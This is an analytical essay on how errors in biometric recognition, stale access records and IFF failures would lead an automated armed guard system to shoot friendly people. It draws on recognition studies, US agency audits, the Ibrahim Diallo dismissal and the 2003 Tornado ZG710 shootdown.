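Fingerprints change less with age than faces do. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* summarises a study by Yoon and Jain, which examined the fingerprint records of 15,597 people over up to 12 years. Similarity scores between two prints from the same person fell significantly as the time between them grew, but overall accuracy stayed stable as long as the images were of high quality. Most people's scores must therefore have started far enough above the match threshold to stay above it as they fell.

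The quality of fingerprint images matters at a workplace. Handling bricks or solvents and washing often can flatten the ridges, and cuts or wet skin can spoil an image on a particular day. A bricklayer may therefore be much harder to recognise than an accountant of the same age.

Current software makes few errors with good prints. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* reports that the company's entry in a NIST test missed three people in 10,000 when searching 1.6 million index-finger images. At most one search in 1,000 for someone not on file produced a false match. The company estimates that its accuracy is five to ten times better than in NIST's 2012 test. These results do not show the error rate for worn fingers, and even three in 10,000 is far above the rate the peaceful site would need.

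A fingerprint reader normally needs a bare finger on or close to its surface, so it cannot identify someone walking across a yard. A weapon that relied on one would have to hold fire until people reached the reader, took off any gloves and presented a finger.

### Clothing, loads and the way a person walks

Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk, and it can work when a face is too small or turned away. Most systems reduce each video frame to a silhouette and convert the sequence into a vector. In *MHRGait*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that a silhouette shows movement only through a changing outline, which clothing, carried objects and obstructions also alter. A long coat can hide the knees, and a backpack changes the shape of the back.

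To separate movement from clothing, Duan and colleagues describe the pose in each frame with 184 numbers, 76 for the body and 108 for the hands. They report the best overall results among comparable pose-based methods on two standard sets of recordings. Adding silhouettes improved accuracy further, so a person's outline also helps identify them, even though clothing changes it.

*Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026) reports the accuracy of a recent method on a collection that varies what people wear and carry:

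| Condition | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Normal walking | 91.1% |
| Umbrella | 89.5% |
| Uniform | 88.8% |
| Bag | 87.2% |
| Carrying an object | 85.3% |
| Changed clothing | 64.0% |
| Night | 28.2% |

Changing clothes reduced accuracy far more than carrying a bag did, and darkness reduced it even more. Infrared cameras, which sentry guns carry, might do better at night. The effect of clothing also varies between collections. In *BarbieGait* (2026), the same established model reached 55 per cent accuracy on one clothing-change test and 91 per cent on another. A method designed for clothing changes added about five points on the first test and three and a half on the second.

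Results fall much further when a model is tested in a new place. For *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) filmed 70 people outdoors in two sessions several weeks apart. Participants walked normally, while pretending to make a phone call, while carrying a bag or in a different jacket. The researchers tested models that other teams had trained on other recordings, using one normal walk per person from the first session to identify the walks from the second. They compared only walks in different directions, which makes the task harder.

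With a fixed third-floor camera, the best model correctly identified the person in 26.8 per cent of normal walks, 24.0 per cent of walks in a different jacket, 23.3 per cent with a bag and 21.9 per cent with a phone. A random guess among 70 people would be right 1.4 per cent of the time, so the models did get some identifying information from the walk. But accuracy was poor even for normal walks, so most of the loss came from the new setting and the change of direction. A site could reduce that loss by training a model on footage of its staff from its own cameras.

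All these gait tests measure how well a system identifies which enrolled person is walking past. An armed system must also decide whether the person is enrolled at all, which is called open-set recognition, and it rejects anyone whose best match scores below a threshold. This threshold causes further false non-matches. An employee with a sprained ankle, for example, may still resemble their own template more than anyone else's but score too low to be accepted.

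### At the gate and at a distance

Face recognition works best when people stop and look at a camera. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes its low error rates to mostly excellent photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of conditions in which the software should work. It allows the head to turn 5 degrees to either side, nod 5 degrees up or down and tilt 8 degrees, so someone looking down at a phone is well outside it.

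Leading software can often recognise a person despite such changes. Grother enrolled his own 2004 portrait among 12 million other people, and ten algorithms found him with high scores in later pictures, including a full profile from 2014. Three other pictures caused trouble. None of the algorithms ranked him in the top 50 for one of them, and only one algorithm found him at all in another. One person's face is not a representative sample, but the results show that software can perform excellently on most pictures and fail completely on a few.

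Komaty and colleagues compared good and bad views of the same 70 people at 100 metres, using enrolment videos from mobile phones. With a zoom lens, the average face was 210 by 250 pixels. At thresholds meant to give a false match rate of one in 1,000, four recognition models failed on between 0.6 and 2.5 per cent of these images. Even the lowest rate is six times the error rate assumed for Kim's site, although participants had stopped and faced the camera for several seconds.

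Without zoom, the face shrank to 18 by 22 pixels. From ground level, the best combination of model, enrolment pictures and 40 video frames recognised people about 80 per cent of the time, at a looser threshold meant to accept one stranger in 100. From the third floor, the models did little better than chance. When the threshold was set to make false rejections and false acceptances equally common, the best model's rate for each was 36.7 per cent. The zoom camera was also on the third floor, so low resolution was probably a bigger problem than height.

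Participants walked towards a camera from 100 metres away to within 3 metres, and all four models recognised them almost perfectly at close range. With stricter thresholds, people had to come closer before the software recognised them. A weapon that must decide at long range would therefore have a much higher *f* than one that can wait until people reach the gate. The SGR-A1 can reportedly fire much further than the 100 metres tested.

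BRIAR, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, develops long-range recognition of people. *AttriBE* (2026) describes the programme's recordings of 2,077 people in varying clothes, filmed from 100 metres to a kilometre away and also from drones, with blur and air turbulence affecting the footage. In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) tested a system called FarSight on the programme's difficult recordings of 424 people. FarSight combines face, gait and body shape, and gives more weight to the face when the face image is good.

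| Evidence used | Missed in one-to-one checks, face visible | Missed in one-to-one checks, face not usable | Missed in open-set search, face visible | Missed in open-set search, face not usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 33.6% | 69.3% | 57.1% | 82.5% |
| Gait | 33.7% | 38.8% | 75.9% | 78.3% |
| Body shape | 44.6% | 52.2% | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| All three | 16.9% | 35.0% | 44.9% | 69.3% |

The one-to-one checks test whether a person is who they claim to be, with one false acceptance in 1,000. The open-set searches allow a false match in one in 100 searches for strangers. A weapon that has to identify approaching people without a claimed name must run an open-set search. With the face visible, FarSight missed 44.9 per cent of enrolled people. By the 1/*f* limit, a failed match would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 2.2, barely higher than the ratio for the covered face on a freezing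 morning.

FarSight's one-to-one recognition rate with visible faces rose from 48.7 per cent in the previous version to 83.1 per cent. FarSight also did better than three other systems in NIST's 2025 test of faces in video, which used BRIAR recordings and one frontal photograph per enrolled person. In open-set search, it missed 32 per cent, another BRIAR team's system missed 54 per cent, and two commercial systems missed 53 and 66 per cent. The recordings are deliberately hard, and a site with good lenses and short distances should do better.

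Stricter thresholds make long-range recognition reject many more of the right people. *TransFIRA+* (2026) tested recognition by body alone on BRIAR recordings. Its baseline accepted 59 per cent of the right people at a false match rate of one in 1,000, 33 per cent at one in 10,000 and 9 per cent at one in a million. Giving clearer images more weight raised these figures by at most three percentage points.

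A system can also lose track of someone it has already recognised. Liu and colleagues describe how an ordinary tracking program swapped people's identities after they crossed in front of one another. If that happened at the site, the system could treat an intruder as Kim and no longer recognise Kim. Their tracker now stores each person's appearance to reduce such swaps. They also found that their main detector sometimes mistook traffic cones for people, so they added a second detector to catch these errors.

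### Differences between demographic groups

The rates of false non-matches and false matches vary between groups for different reasons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* links the variation in false non-matches mainly to image quality. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and one at a fixed height films very tall or very short people from an unfavourable angle. At the site, these employees would face a higher risk of being shot every day they came to work, because the camera stays in the same place. Better lighting and several cameras at different heights can reduce this risk.

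Age and sex also affect recognition. In the border tests that Grother presents, men were easier to recognise than women, except in the teenage years. A site's average *f* can therefore look acceptable even when *f* is considerably higher for some groups, such as older women.

The rate of false matches varies between groups of people even when the portraits are excellent. According to NIST, false matches arise mainly because faces are anatomically similar, and the rates can differ between groups when the training data contain too few people from one group. NIST measures these rates by comparing people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. For one algorithm and men aged 20 to 35, Grother reports rates from one in 24,000 to one in 1,550, depending on the region, at a threshold that was supposed to give about one in 33,000 overall.

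That difference grows with the length of the list. If the comparisons were independent, and all 2,000 employees and an intruder belonged to the group with the lower rate, the intruder would have about an 8 per cent chance of matching at least one template. If they all belonged to the group with the higher rate, the chance would be about 73 per cent. Few sites are so uniform, but a workforce with many people from one region would come closer to these figures.

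With a whitelist, a false match usually spares the person at the gate. Much public concern about face recognition involves a different use, in which police and shops search for suspects and a false match harms an innocent person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. It also describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid confronted customers after false matches, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods.

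A site could raise the threshold to reduce false matches in one group, but a single higher threshold would increase false non-matches for everyone. Separate thresholds for each group would avoid this only if the system could correctly assign people to groups before identifying them.

### Updating the template

A site can keep up with changing faces by changing the templates. The simplest method is to ask everyone for a new photograph at regular intervals. The German test centre regularly updated its participants' reference records. An automatic method adjusts the template after each accepted match:

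new template = (1 − *a*) × old template + *a* × new sample

With *a* at 0.1, each accepted sample contributes a tenth of the new template. If Kim's face changes at a steady pace, the template falls behind until it lags by about 1/*a*, or ten, updates, and then the lag stops growing. With one update a week, the system would compare Kim's face with how it looked about ten weeks earlier, even after 15 years at the site.

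The same rule can move a template towards the wrong person. Suppose the system accepts Kim's brother as Kim. The template moves a tenth of the way towards the brother's face, which makes his next acceptance more likely. After seven acceptances in a row, it has moved more than halfway. Kim's own visits would pull it back, but Kim may be away on a long holiday. When Kim returns, the system may no longer recognise Kim, in which case the false matches will have led to a false positive. An intruder could also cause this drift deliberately.

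A designer can require a higher match score to update a stored template than to open the gate. This keeps more impostors' samples out of the template, but employees whose appearance is changing quickly also score too low for an update. They need updates most, because their faces keep changing while their templates stay the same.

Automatic updating fails when a person's appearance or gait changes suddenly. After a facial injury, the new sample doesn't match, so the system has no confirmed sample to learn from. If the weapon fires after the first failed match, the injured person has no chance to enrol again. Someone who has had surgery could re-enrol outside the protected area before returning to work, but an employee burned inside the plant could not.

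Several templates per person can cover changes that the site can foresee, such as Kim adding or removing glasses, a beard or a helmet. In the zoom images of Komaty and colleagues, using 20 enrolment pictures instead of one lowered the best model's failures from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent at the stricter threshold, and three pictures achieved most of that gain. But storing the pictures as separate templates lengthens the list. Five templates for each of 2,000 employees would require 10,000 comparisons and a stricter threshold.

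## When a person's job, employer or name changes

Even if the system recognises Kim correctly, its record of Kim's entitlement may be out of date, because the entitlement can change whenever Kim's job, employer or name does. Someone has to enter each change, and several computers have to pass it on before the gate can apply it.

### How a permission reaches the gate

The chain usually starts with the employer's personnel record, which lists Kim's name, job, manager and contract dates. A directory, the central database of people and accounts that other systems consult, copies some of these details. Rules in the directory then give Kim roles, such as "pump operator, day shift", which might include access to the main gate and the pump house on weekdays. The badge system attaches these permissions to the number on Kim's card, or to Kim's template at the armed site, and sends them to site controllers,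 small computers that each run a gate or a group of doors. A controller often keeps a local (cached) copy of the permissions so that the gate still works when the network fails.

An update can be late because a manager hasn't signed a form or because the systems exchange data only at night. It can get lost if one system rejects the file and nobody reads the error message. If a clerk picks the wrong person named Kim, the update may arrive on time but leave two people with the wrong permissions.

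*Personnel Security Clearances and Badge Access Controls for Separated Employees* (2021), an audit by the US Department of Energy's inspector general, describes the steps involved when someone left the department's headquarters. The office they had worked for had to tell the badge office, which collected and destroyed their card. Security officials ended the person's clearance, and the employing office updated USAccess, a government database of staff cards. The badge, personnel and security databases were not linked, so the offices passed paperwork to one another. USAccess was out of date for 46 per cent of the people who had left headquarters. At Sandia National Laboratories, which had linked its badge and personnel systems, the figure was 18 per cent.

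NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) requires an organisation to notify its account managers when someone leaves or transfers, and to review a transferred person's access to computers and buildings, but it lets each organisation set the deadlines. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cover how to prove and authenticate a person's identity, not what that person may then do. A site could follow both and still take several days to update someone's permissions after they change jobs.

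### Kim's record from hiring to departure

Kim starts work on a Monday. The site can load Kim's entitlement the week before with a future start date, as it can for most planned changes. But if the manager approves the request only on Tuesday, Kim arrives on Monday with a signed contract and no entitlement. Short-term staff may not be in the main database at all. The Department of Energy could exempt people hired for 180 days or fewer from the federal card, and Sandia gave local badges to staff without clearances. An armed system would have to combine the lists for all these groups.

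Two years later Kim moves from the pump house to the control room. This takes two updates, one to add the new permission and one to remove the old. If only the removal arrives, Kim can enter neither room. In practice the removal is more likely to be missed, because an extra permission doesn't stop anyone from working. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that 2,797 people changed offices within FEMA, the US disaster agency, between October 2020 and January 2022, and that FEMA could not show it had removed the access they no longer needed. FedScoop reports a similar failure at US Customs and Border Protection. Both findings concern access to computer systems rather than physical gates.

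Kim then takes six months' parental leave, and the site suspends the badge as a precaution. If Kim comes back a week early to cover for a sick colleague, the manager knows about the change, but the badge is still suspended. A rule that disables any account after 90 days without use would have the same effect, even if nobody had recorded the leave.

During the leave, Kim Larsen marries and becomes Kim Weber. The personnel office changes the surname on Monday, but the badge system still lists Larsen. That night an automatic check compares the two databases by name and finds no Kim Larsen among the staff. It correctly follows its rule for people who have left and disables the badge, so Kim can't get in.

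A permanent number for each person, used in every database, would prevent this. The Department of Energy OIG found that not all of the department's systems had one. When the auditors searched USAccess by name for 10,129 people who had left, they found no match for 4,326. Inconsistent middle names and aliases explained some of these failures, but other people had probably never had a federal card. At Sandia, which used local badges, only 27 per cent of names matched. Even with Sandia excluded, about 35 per cent of names had no match, and the audit does not separate inconsistent names from missing cards.

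The department also compared its clearance database with its employee system every month. In January and February 2018, more than half of the people with clearances did not match the employee data. The auditors recommended regular comparisons like these, which make sense if a person investigates each mismatch. If software had automatically cancelled every clearance without a match, more than half of the holders would have lost their clearances, probably including many who still worked there.

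Suppose Kim resigns on a Friday and returns on Monday as a contractor, doing the same work for another employer. If the order to cancel Kim's old record arrives after the new record has been created, it may cancel both. Department of Energy officials had an informal remedy. When they knew someone was moving to a contractor, they sometimes waited up to 14 days before ending the clearance. They told auditors they did this to reduce paperwork and had since stopped.

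### Five stale records at any moment

Suppose that the site's 2,000 people have 600 status changes a year, and each takes three days on average to reach the gate. The number of stale records at any moment is the rate of changes multiplied by the average delay:

600 × 3 / 365 ≈ 4.9

About five records are therefore out of date at any time. This number depends on the average delay, so a few very late updates can raise it considerably. If six of the 600 changes are missed and the records stay wrong for half a year each, they add three more out-of-date records at any time.

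The effect of a stale record depends on the kind of change that was missed. Suppose 200 of the changes are arrivals, 200 are departures and 200 are changes of job, name or contract that make the old entitlement useless. Between one and two of the five stale records then belong to former staff who are still on the whitelist, and the other three or so belong to current staff whom the gate will wrongly refuse.

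If each of these current employees passes the gate four times a day, together they would fail about 13 checks a day. That is 1.6 failures per 1,000 friendly encounters, more than the one in 1,000 assumed earlier for face recognition. Even if face recognition were flawless, the 1/*f* limit means that the lack of a valid entitlement would have a likelihood ratio of at most about 600. Even odds at the peaceful site require a ratio of 2.92 million.

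As with faces, the same few people fail repeatedly until someone corrects their records. A weapon that fired at the first failure would kill up to 400 people a year, one for each arrival or change that reached the gate's list too late. Entering planned changes in advance would greatly reduce that number, but would not help with a sudden reassignment, an emergency repair crew or an early return from leave.

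The site recorded all of these people as its own, or meant to. Friendly people who were never enrolled, such as firefighters, have no record to correct.

### Five hundred new identities overnight

A merger can change as many records in one night as normally change in a year. Suppose a larger company buys the firm that employs 500 of the people at a site, and at midnight all 500 get a new employer, staff number and badge. If 2 per cent of the records go wrong in the transfer, ten people have no valid entitlement the next morning.

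The 2 per cent is an assumption, but ordinary errors could produce it. Both companies may have an employee number 4071, so one person's record overwrites the other's. An import program may reject names with accents, or fill an empty contract field with the date of the merger. If staff match the old and new records by name, every changed surname may cause another error.

With one intruder a year, the expected number of intruders on that day is 1/365. The odds that a person without a valid entitlement is hostile are about 1 to 3,650, not counting anyone the cameras fail to recognise. If the transfer were ten times as accurate, with only one wrong record, the odds would still be 1 to 365. The site's operators also know the date in advance, so they can predict that there will be errors that morning, though not whose records will be wrong.

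The site could accept both old and new entitlements for two weeks. This would save the ten employees if their old records were intact, but anyone who lost their job in the merger would also keep their access during that time.

Contract changes cause smaller versions of the same problem. When a cleaning company loses a contract, its successor may hire the same cleaners to do the same work in the same rooms. But their badges are cancelled when the old contract ends, and a new sponsor has to request replacements. At the US Department of Transportation alone, just over 1,000 service contracts ended in fiscal years 2020 and 2021, according to its Office of Inspector General. Most ended during the pandemic, when the department's own staff were mostly working from home.

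### The dismissal of Ibrahim Diallo

Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer in Los Angeles, lost his access in this way in March 2017. He published his account in 2018, and the press reports on the case are all based on what he wrote or said. The BBC's *The man who was fired by a machine* (2018) says he was eight months into a three-year contract when his key card stopped working. A security guard let him in, and his manager promised to order a new card.

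iTWire's *Sacked by AI, tech worker found humans could do nothing* (2018) gives the fullest chronology. On 10 March a supervisor at the gate could not print him a temporary pass because the system showed his name in red. His director asked the support staff what was wrong and learned that his employment had ended on 1 March. After he had lost access to almost every computer system, two security guards escorted him out. In iTWire's version this happened two days after the card first failed, whereas the BBC's has it the next day and ABC's *A robot didn't take Ibrahim's job, but it did fire him* (2018), based on an interview, a few days later.

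According to all three reports, Diallo was dismissed because his original manager failed to renew his contract in the new system. A larger company had bought Diallo's employer, which had laid off the manager. Diallo told ABC that when the recorded end date arrived, the system started the dismissal without anyone's approval and sent hundreds of emails telling people to remove parts of his access. Each completed order triggered another, and nobody could re-enable his card once the system had disabled it. His superiors took three weeks to find the cause. He wasn't paid for those weeks, and the company had to rehire him as a new employee with a new card.

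iTWire presented the case as an early example of AI keeping someone from work. The Conversation's *This man was fired by a computer* disagrees, and describes an old-fashioned, badly designed system that a human error had set off. The reported facts support the second reading, since a missed renewal and a fixed sequence of orders explain everything that happened.

Nobody doubted who Diallo was. Tesio's *The Machine Fired Me* reproduces a passage from Diallo's post in which he knew one of the guards by name. His manager and his furious director also knew that he still worked there, but the guards followed the emails. Better face recognition would not have protected him at an armed site, because it would have matched him more reliably to a record that marked him as dismissed.

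iTWire's dates also suggest a delay. The building still admitted Diallo on about 8 March, a week after the recorded end of his employment. Unless someone had backdated that entry, the incorrect dismissal took a week to reach the gate, and he kept his access during that week only because the gate's copy was out of date.

One man's account isn't enough to establish how often this happens. ABC reports that many people told Diallo of similar experiences, but nobody seems to have counted such cases.

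### Former staff who stay on the list

Auditors have counted the opposite error, in which former staff keep their access. Department of Energy cards show who may be eligible for access to classified matter or nuclear material. The department's auditors checked the card records of 2,703 people who had left and found that 1,059, or 39 per cent, were out of date. One person who had left in November 2015 was still listed as active in July 2018, and some of the others with outdated records had died.

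The 39 per cent overstates how many people could still get in. In 756 of the 1,059 cases, the database listed the card as destroyed, and only the employment status was wrong. For 199 of the other 303, the auditors found no evidence that anyone had destroyed the card. Those 199 people are about 7 per cent of all the leavers checked, and some of their cards may have been destroyed without a record. The wrong employment statuses still matter for a whitelist, because a system that identifies people by face would rely on employment status, the field most often wrong, instead of a card.

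Audits found the same kind of failure at four other US agencies: ICE, which enforces immigration law (Nextgov, *Cracks in ICE’s access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds*, 2023); USCIS, which handles visas and citizenship (HSToday); FEMA (Department of Homeland Security OIG, *FEMA Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems*, 2023); and the Department of Transportation (HSToday, *OIG Finds Access Security Weaknesses at the Department of Transportation*).

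| Agency | What auditors checked | Access not removed or record not updated on time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | Access of 190 leavers | 159 (84%) | Nextgov |
| FEMA | Leavers' computer accounts | 75% | Department of Homeland Security OIG |
| Department of Energy | Card records of 2,703 leavers | 1,059 (39%) | Department of Energy OIG |
| USCIS | Network access of 297 leavers | 98 (33%) | HSToday |
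| Department of Transportation | 1,184 contractor cards | 294 (25%) | HSToday |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because an account left open for a day can count the same as one left open for a year. At ICE, 25 of the 159 people still had access at least 45 days after leaving. The Department of Transportation collected another 77 cards between 1 and 646 days late. At FEMA, backup controls eventually closed 214 of the 263 accounts that staff had not closed promptly.

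Contractors are especially hard to track because the agency that issues their cards doesn't employ them. FCW's *Watchdog* (2020) reports that the General Services Administration, which manages US government buildings, could not account for 15,000 contractor cards in a 2016 audit, and had not collected cards from 445 contract workers who failed background checks. Government Executive's *VA watchdog warns of security risks from undocumented PIV cards* (2021) describes a review of 46 contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, none of which had proper proof that workers had returned their cards. The department therefore couldn't tell whether those cards were still in use.

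Repeated audits have not removed the problem. Department of Energy inspectors reported similar faults in 2003, 2005 and 2006. The Department of Homeland Security OIG (2018) still found weak controls over departing contractors' cards after earlier findings in 2007 and 2010.

A weapon that spares everyone on its list would spare the people these errors leave on it, so the audits don't measure how many current employees it would shoot. They do show that large organisations often fail to pass a change of status from one database to another, even under legal duties and regular inspection. The same failure can delay a new employee's permission. The two kinds of error could occur at very different rates, though, because an employee who can't get in complains at once, while a former employee whose badge still works has no reason to.

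### Fast removal and short expiry

An organisation that has just failed such an audit will want to remove people faster. It can revoke an entitlement when someone leaves, or set every entitlement to expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Expiry removes people who have left without anyone reporting it, but every renewal is another chance to exclude a current employee by mistake, as happened to Diallo.

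Suppose entitlements expire every *T* days, one renewal in 1,000 fails, and 200 of the site's 2,000 people leave each year. If the site relies on expiry alone to remove access, someone who leaves keeps it for *T*/2 days on average.

| Entitlement expires every | Current staff wrongly excluded per year | Former staff still listed at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 2 | 100 |
| 30 days | 24 | 8 |
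| 7 days | 104 | 2 |
| 1 day | 730 | 0.3 |

The two numbers in each row multiply to about 200, so halving the number of former staff on the list doubles the number of current staff wrongly excluded. Reducing both numbers requires a more reliable renewal process.

The error rate in the bottom row is tolerable for a door, where it means two phone calls a day to the security office, but not for an armed system. If one in 1,000 departing employees came back to attack the site, there would be one attack every five years. Changing from yearly to daily expiry would prevent at most one attack in that time, but the system would shoot about 3,600 more employees, far more than the 2,000 who work there.

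Revocation avoids the repeated renewals, but it depends on someone reporting the departure. The Department of Energy gave the employing office two working days to report a departure and the security office another two to end the clearance. In a hand-picked sample of 235 leavers, 30 per cent of clearances were not ended within the four-day limit, and 11 per cent were still active after 90 days. Headquarters officials said their security officers processed 95 per cent of these cases within two days of receiving the written notice. The auditors couldn't verify this, but if it is true, most of the delay occurred before the security office received the notice.

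Faster revocation also leaves less time to catch a mistaken removal order. If one in every 100 removals affects someone who still works at the site, because they share a name with a person who left or have returned as a contractor, the site's 200 departures a year lead to two wrong removals. Waiting a day and calling the person's manager would catch many of these, but everyone who had actually left would keep their access for an extra day.

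### When the gate works from an old copy

Cards such as the US federal one carry electronic certificates, signed statements that a particular cryptographic key belongs to the cardholder. A card reader checks the issuer's signature and the expiry date, but neither changes when the person leaves the job. One Department of Energy employee who left in November 2016 had a card valid until November 2020. To detect a cancelled certificate, the card reader must download the revocation list that the issuer publishes at intervals or query the issuer's server about that certificate.

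Both methods depend on how recent the data is. If a controller downloads a new list or set of permissions once a day, its copy is on average half a day old. At 600 changes a year, this adds about 0.8 stale records to the existing five. Two gates may also hold copies of different ages, so Kim could pass through the north gate in the morning and fail the check at the south gate at lunch.

A designer must also decide what the controller does when it can't get a new copy of the list. If it keeps using the old one, former staff stay on the list until the connection returns. If it rejects any permission it can't confirm, a network fault during the morning arrivals could make it treat all 2,000 employees as unknown within an hour. Everyone would then fail the check, so failing it would not be evidence of hostility. Locked doors in secure buildings can reasonably use the stricter rule, because people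 can wait outside unharmed until someone fixes the network.

A site can more easily remove people quickly and still include them safely if it keeps one list of people who may open doors and another of people the weapon must not fire on. Someone who resigns could come off the first list within minutes but stay on the second for months. New staff could join the second list when they sign their contracts, before anyone has settled their roles, and a merger or a change of surname would not remove anybody from it. The site would still need reliable templates for everyone on the second list, and a longer list raises the chance that a stranger matches someone on it.

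A former employee with a grudge could then approach without being shot, but would still meet a locked door and a guard, which are enough to deal with most former employees. During the Department of Energy audit, an official saw a man who no longer worked at headquarters walk in with his old badge and go to his workspace in a restricted area. The official reported him, and security staff contacted the man and recovered the badge without further trouble. If an armed system had guarded the entrance, a record updated on time could have led it to kill him.

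## Coded replies between friendly forces, and what silence means

Armed forces have much the same problem with aircraft as a guarded site has with staff. Friendly aircraft come and go faster than anyone could update a list of them, and on a radar screen they can look like missiles. The main remedy is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio challenge that many missile batteries use. A friendly aircraft identifies itself with a coded reply, so the battery needs no record of that aircraft or its crew.

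American or allied weapons nevertheless shot down six American and British aircraft in the cases below, killing three people. These cases are direct evidence of how radios, radars and crews fail, but any lesson for a weapon that recognises people is an inference.

### Challenge and reply

An interrogator is a radio linked to the radar of a missile battery, ship or fighter. It sends a signal towards an aircraft, and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. If the code is valid, the operator's screen shows the aircraft as friendly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of a British inquiry, lists five modes of identification friend or foe (IFF), which can work together or alone.

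Mode 1 uses an unencrypted code. All coalition aircraft used it in Iraq in 2003, but an enemy who overheard the code could copy it. Mode 4 uses encryption. In simplified form, both sides hold a secret key *k*, and the interrogator sends a challenge *c* that differs each time. The transponder computes

*r* = F(*k*, *c*)

and sends back *r*. The interrogator does the same calculation and accepts the reply if the two results agree. A recording of an old reply is useless against a new challenge, and nobody can work out the new reply without the key.

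Forces change their keys on a schedule so that a stolen key soon becomes useless. Someone has to load the new key into every transponder and interrogator before the changeover. Keys expire like staff entitlements, except that every friendly aircraft's key expires at the same moment. After that, an aircraft with only the old key can't give a valid reply, even if its radio works.

*Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes how Mode 5 improves on its predecessor, Mode 4. Its encryption is stronger, and each transponder waits a random time before replying, so replies from aircraft flying close together don't overlap. Mode 5 also has a "lethal interrogation", a last challenge before a weapon fires, which can draw a reply even from a transponder left in standby.

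A valid IFF reply in any mode shows that the aircraft carries a working transponder with the right code or key. This is close to a test of entitlement, but it does not identify who is flying.

### Why a reply proves more than a silence

Suppose friendly aircraft answer correctly 96 times in 100, and an enemy gives a valid reply once in 10,000 attempts. A valid reply then divides the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 9,600. Silence multiplies those odds by at most 25, because the 1/*f* limit applies here too, with *f* now the share of friends who fail to answer.

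A failure rate of 4 per cent can occur even with good equipment. For a friend to answer, the transponder must work, both sides must hold the same key, the interrogator must work and the signal must get through. If each condition holds 99 times in 100, all four hold about 96 times in 100.

| Cause of silence | Which friends it affects | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder has no power | One aircraft | Its crew, if the cockpit shows a warning |
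| Aircraft has the wrong key | One aircraft, or all those loaded from the same source | Anyone who challenges it before the mission |
| Battery has the wrong key or no codes | Every friend that the battery challenges | The battery's crew |
| Interrogator or display is faulty | Every friend that the battery challenges | The battery's crew, if they check it |
| Terrain or the aircraft's own body blocks the signal | Aircraft in certain positions | Often nobody |

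A fault in the battery's own equipment is worse than a fault in one aircraft because the battery then receives no replies from any friendly aircraft. A missing reply no longer helps distinguish friend from enemy, but it looks the same on the screen as it did when the equipment worked.

Crews can check for a broken interrogator by challenging aircraft they already know to be friendly. Suppose the interrogator is broken 1 per cent of the time, and other causes silence a friendly aircraft 3 per cent of the time. If one known friend fails to answer, there is about a 25 per cent chance that the interrogator is broken. If a second also fails to answer, the chance rises to about 92 per cent, provided the two aircraft do not share a fault such as the same wrong key.

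Kim's site could use this test by having two guards with recently checked templates walk past the cameras every hour. If the system recognised neither, its operators should suspect the cameras and disregard every other failed match.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down the RAF Tornado ZG710, killing the pilot and the navigator. The aircraft was returning from a mission over Iraq and was beginning its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait.

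According to the Ministry of Defence, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system began to track the Tornado. The system displayed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and showed it coming straight at them. The Tornado did not reply to an IFF challenge. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

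The computer had classified ZG710 as an anti-radiation missile from its flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The British Board of Inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The aircraft was following the published speeds and heights for a return to base, but its profile still matched the criteria as it started down.

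The missing reply was already one of the computer's criteria, so a crew who treated the symbol and the silence as separate signs of danger would have counted the silence twice. It is unclear from the inquiry's summary whether this crew did. A guard at a gate could easily make the same mistake if a screen showed both "threat" and "not recognised", and the first label depended on the second.

The Tornado's crew did not know that anything was wrong. Ground staff had tested the Mode 4 equipment successfully before the engines started, although their procedures did not require them to test the other modes. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. The navigator checked the switches at the proper times. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure, and investigators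 found that some power failures might not show in the cockpit. The RAF had procedures for returning without IFF, but a crew could follow them only if they knew their IFF had failed. The Board also found the instructions for flying without IFF misleading.

The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Board thought this might have made the codes harder to obtain. Without that equipment, the crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which would have made them more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friend with a broken transponder.

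The Board concluded that the missing Mode 1 codes had made the accident more probable, but this holds only if the aircraft's power failure disabled Mode 4 and left Mode 1 working. In that case, a Mode 1 challenge could have saved the crew. If the failure disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft could not have answered in either mode, and the codes would have made no difference.

The Board believed that if the battery's crew had held fire, the computer would have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats, with little on how to recognise a false alarm.

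The head of RAF Strike Command reviewed the inquiry and recommended two remedies for the fault in the aircraft. Every aircraft should exchange a challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit warning should work for every kind of IFF failure. The Board asked for more research into those failures and for closer coordination between the people who planned the use of the airspace and those who operated in it. By May 2004, the ministry was carrying out the recommendations.

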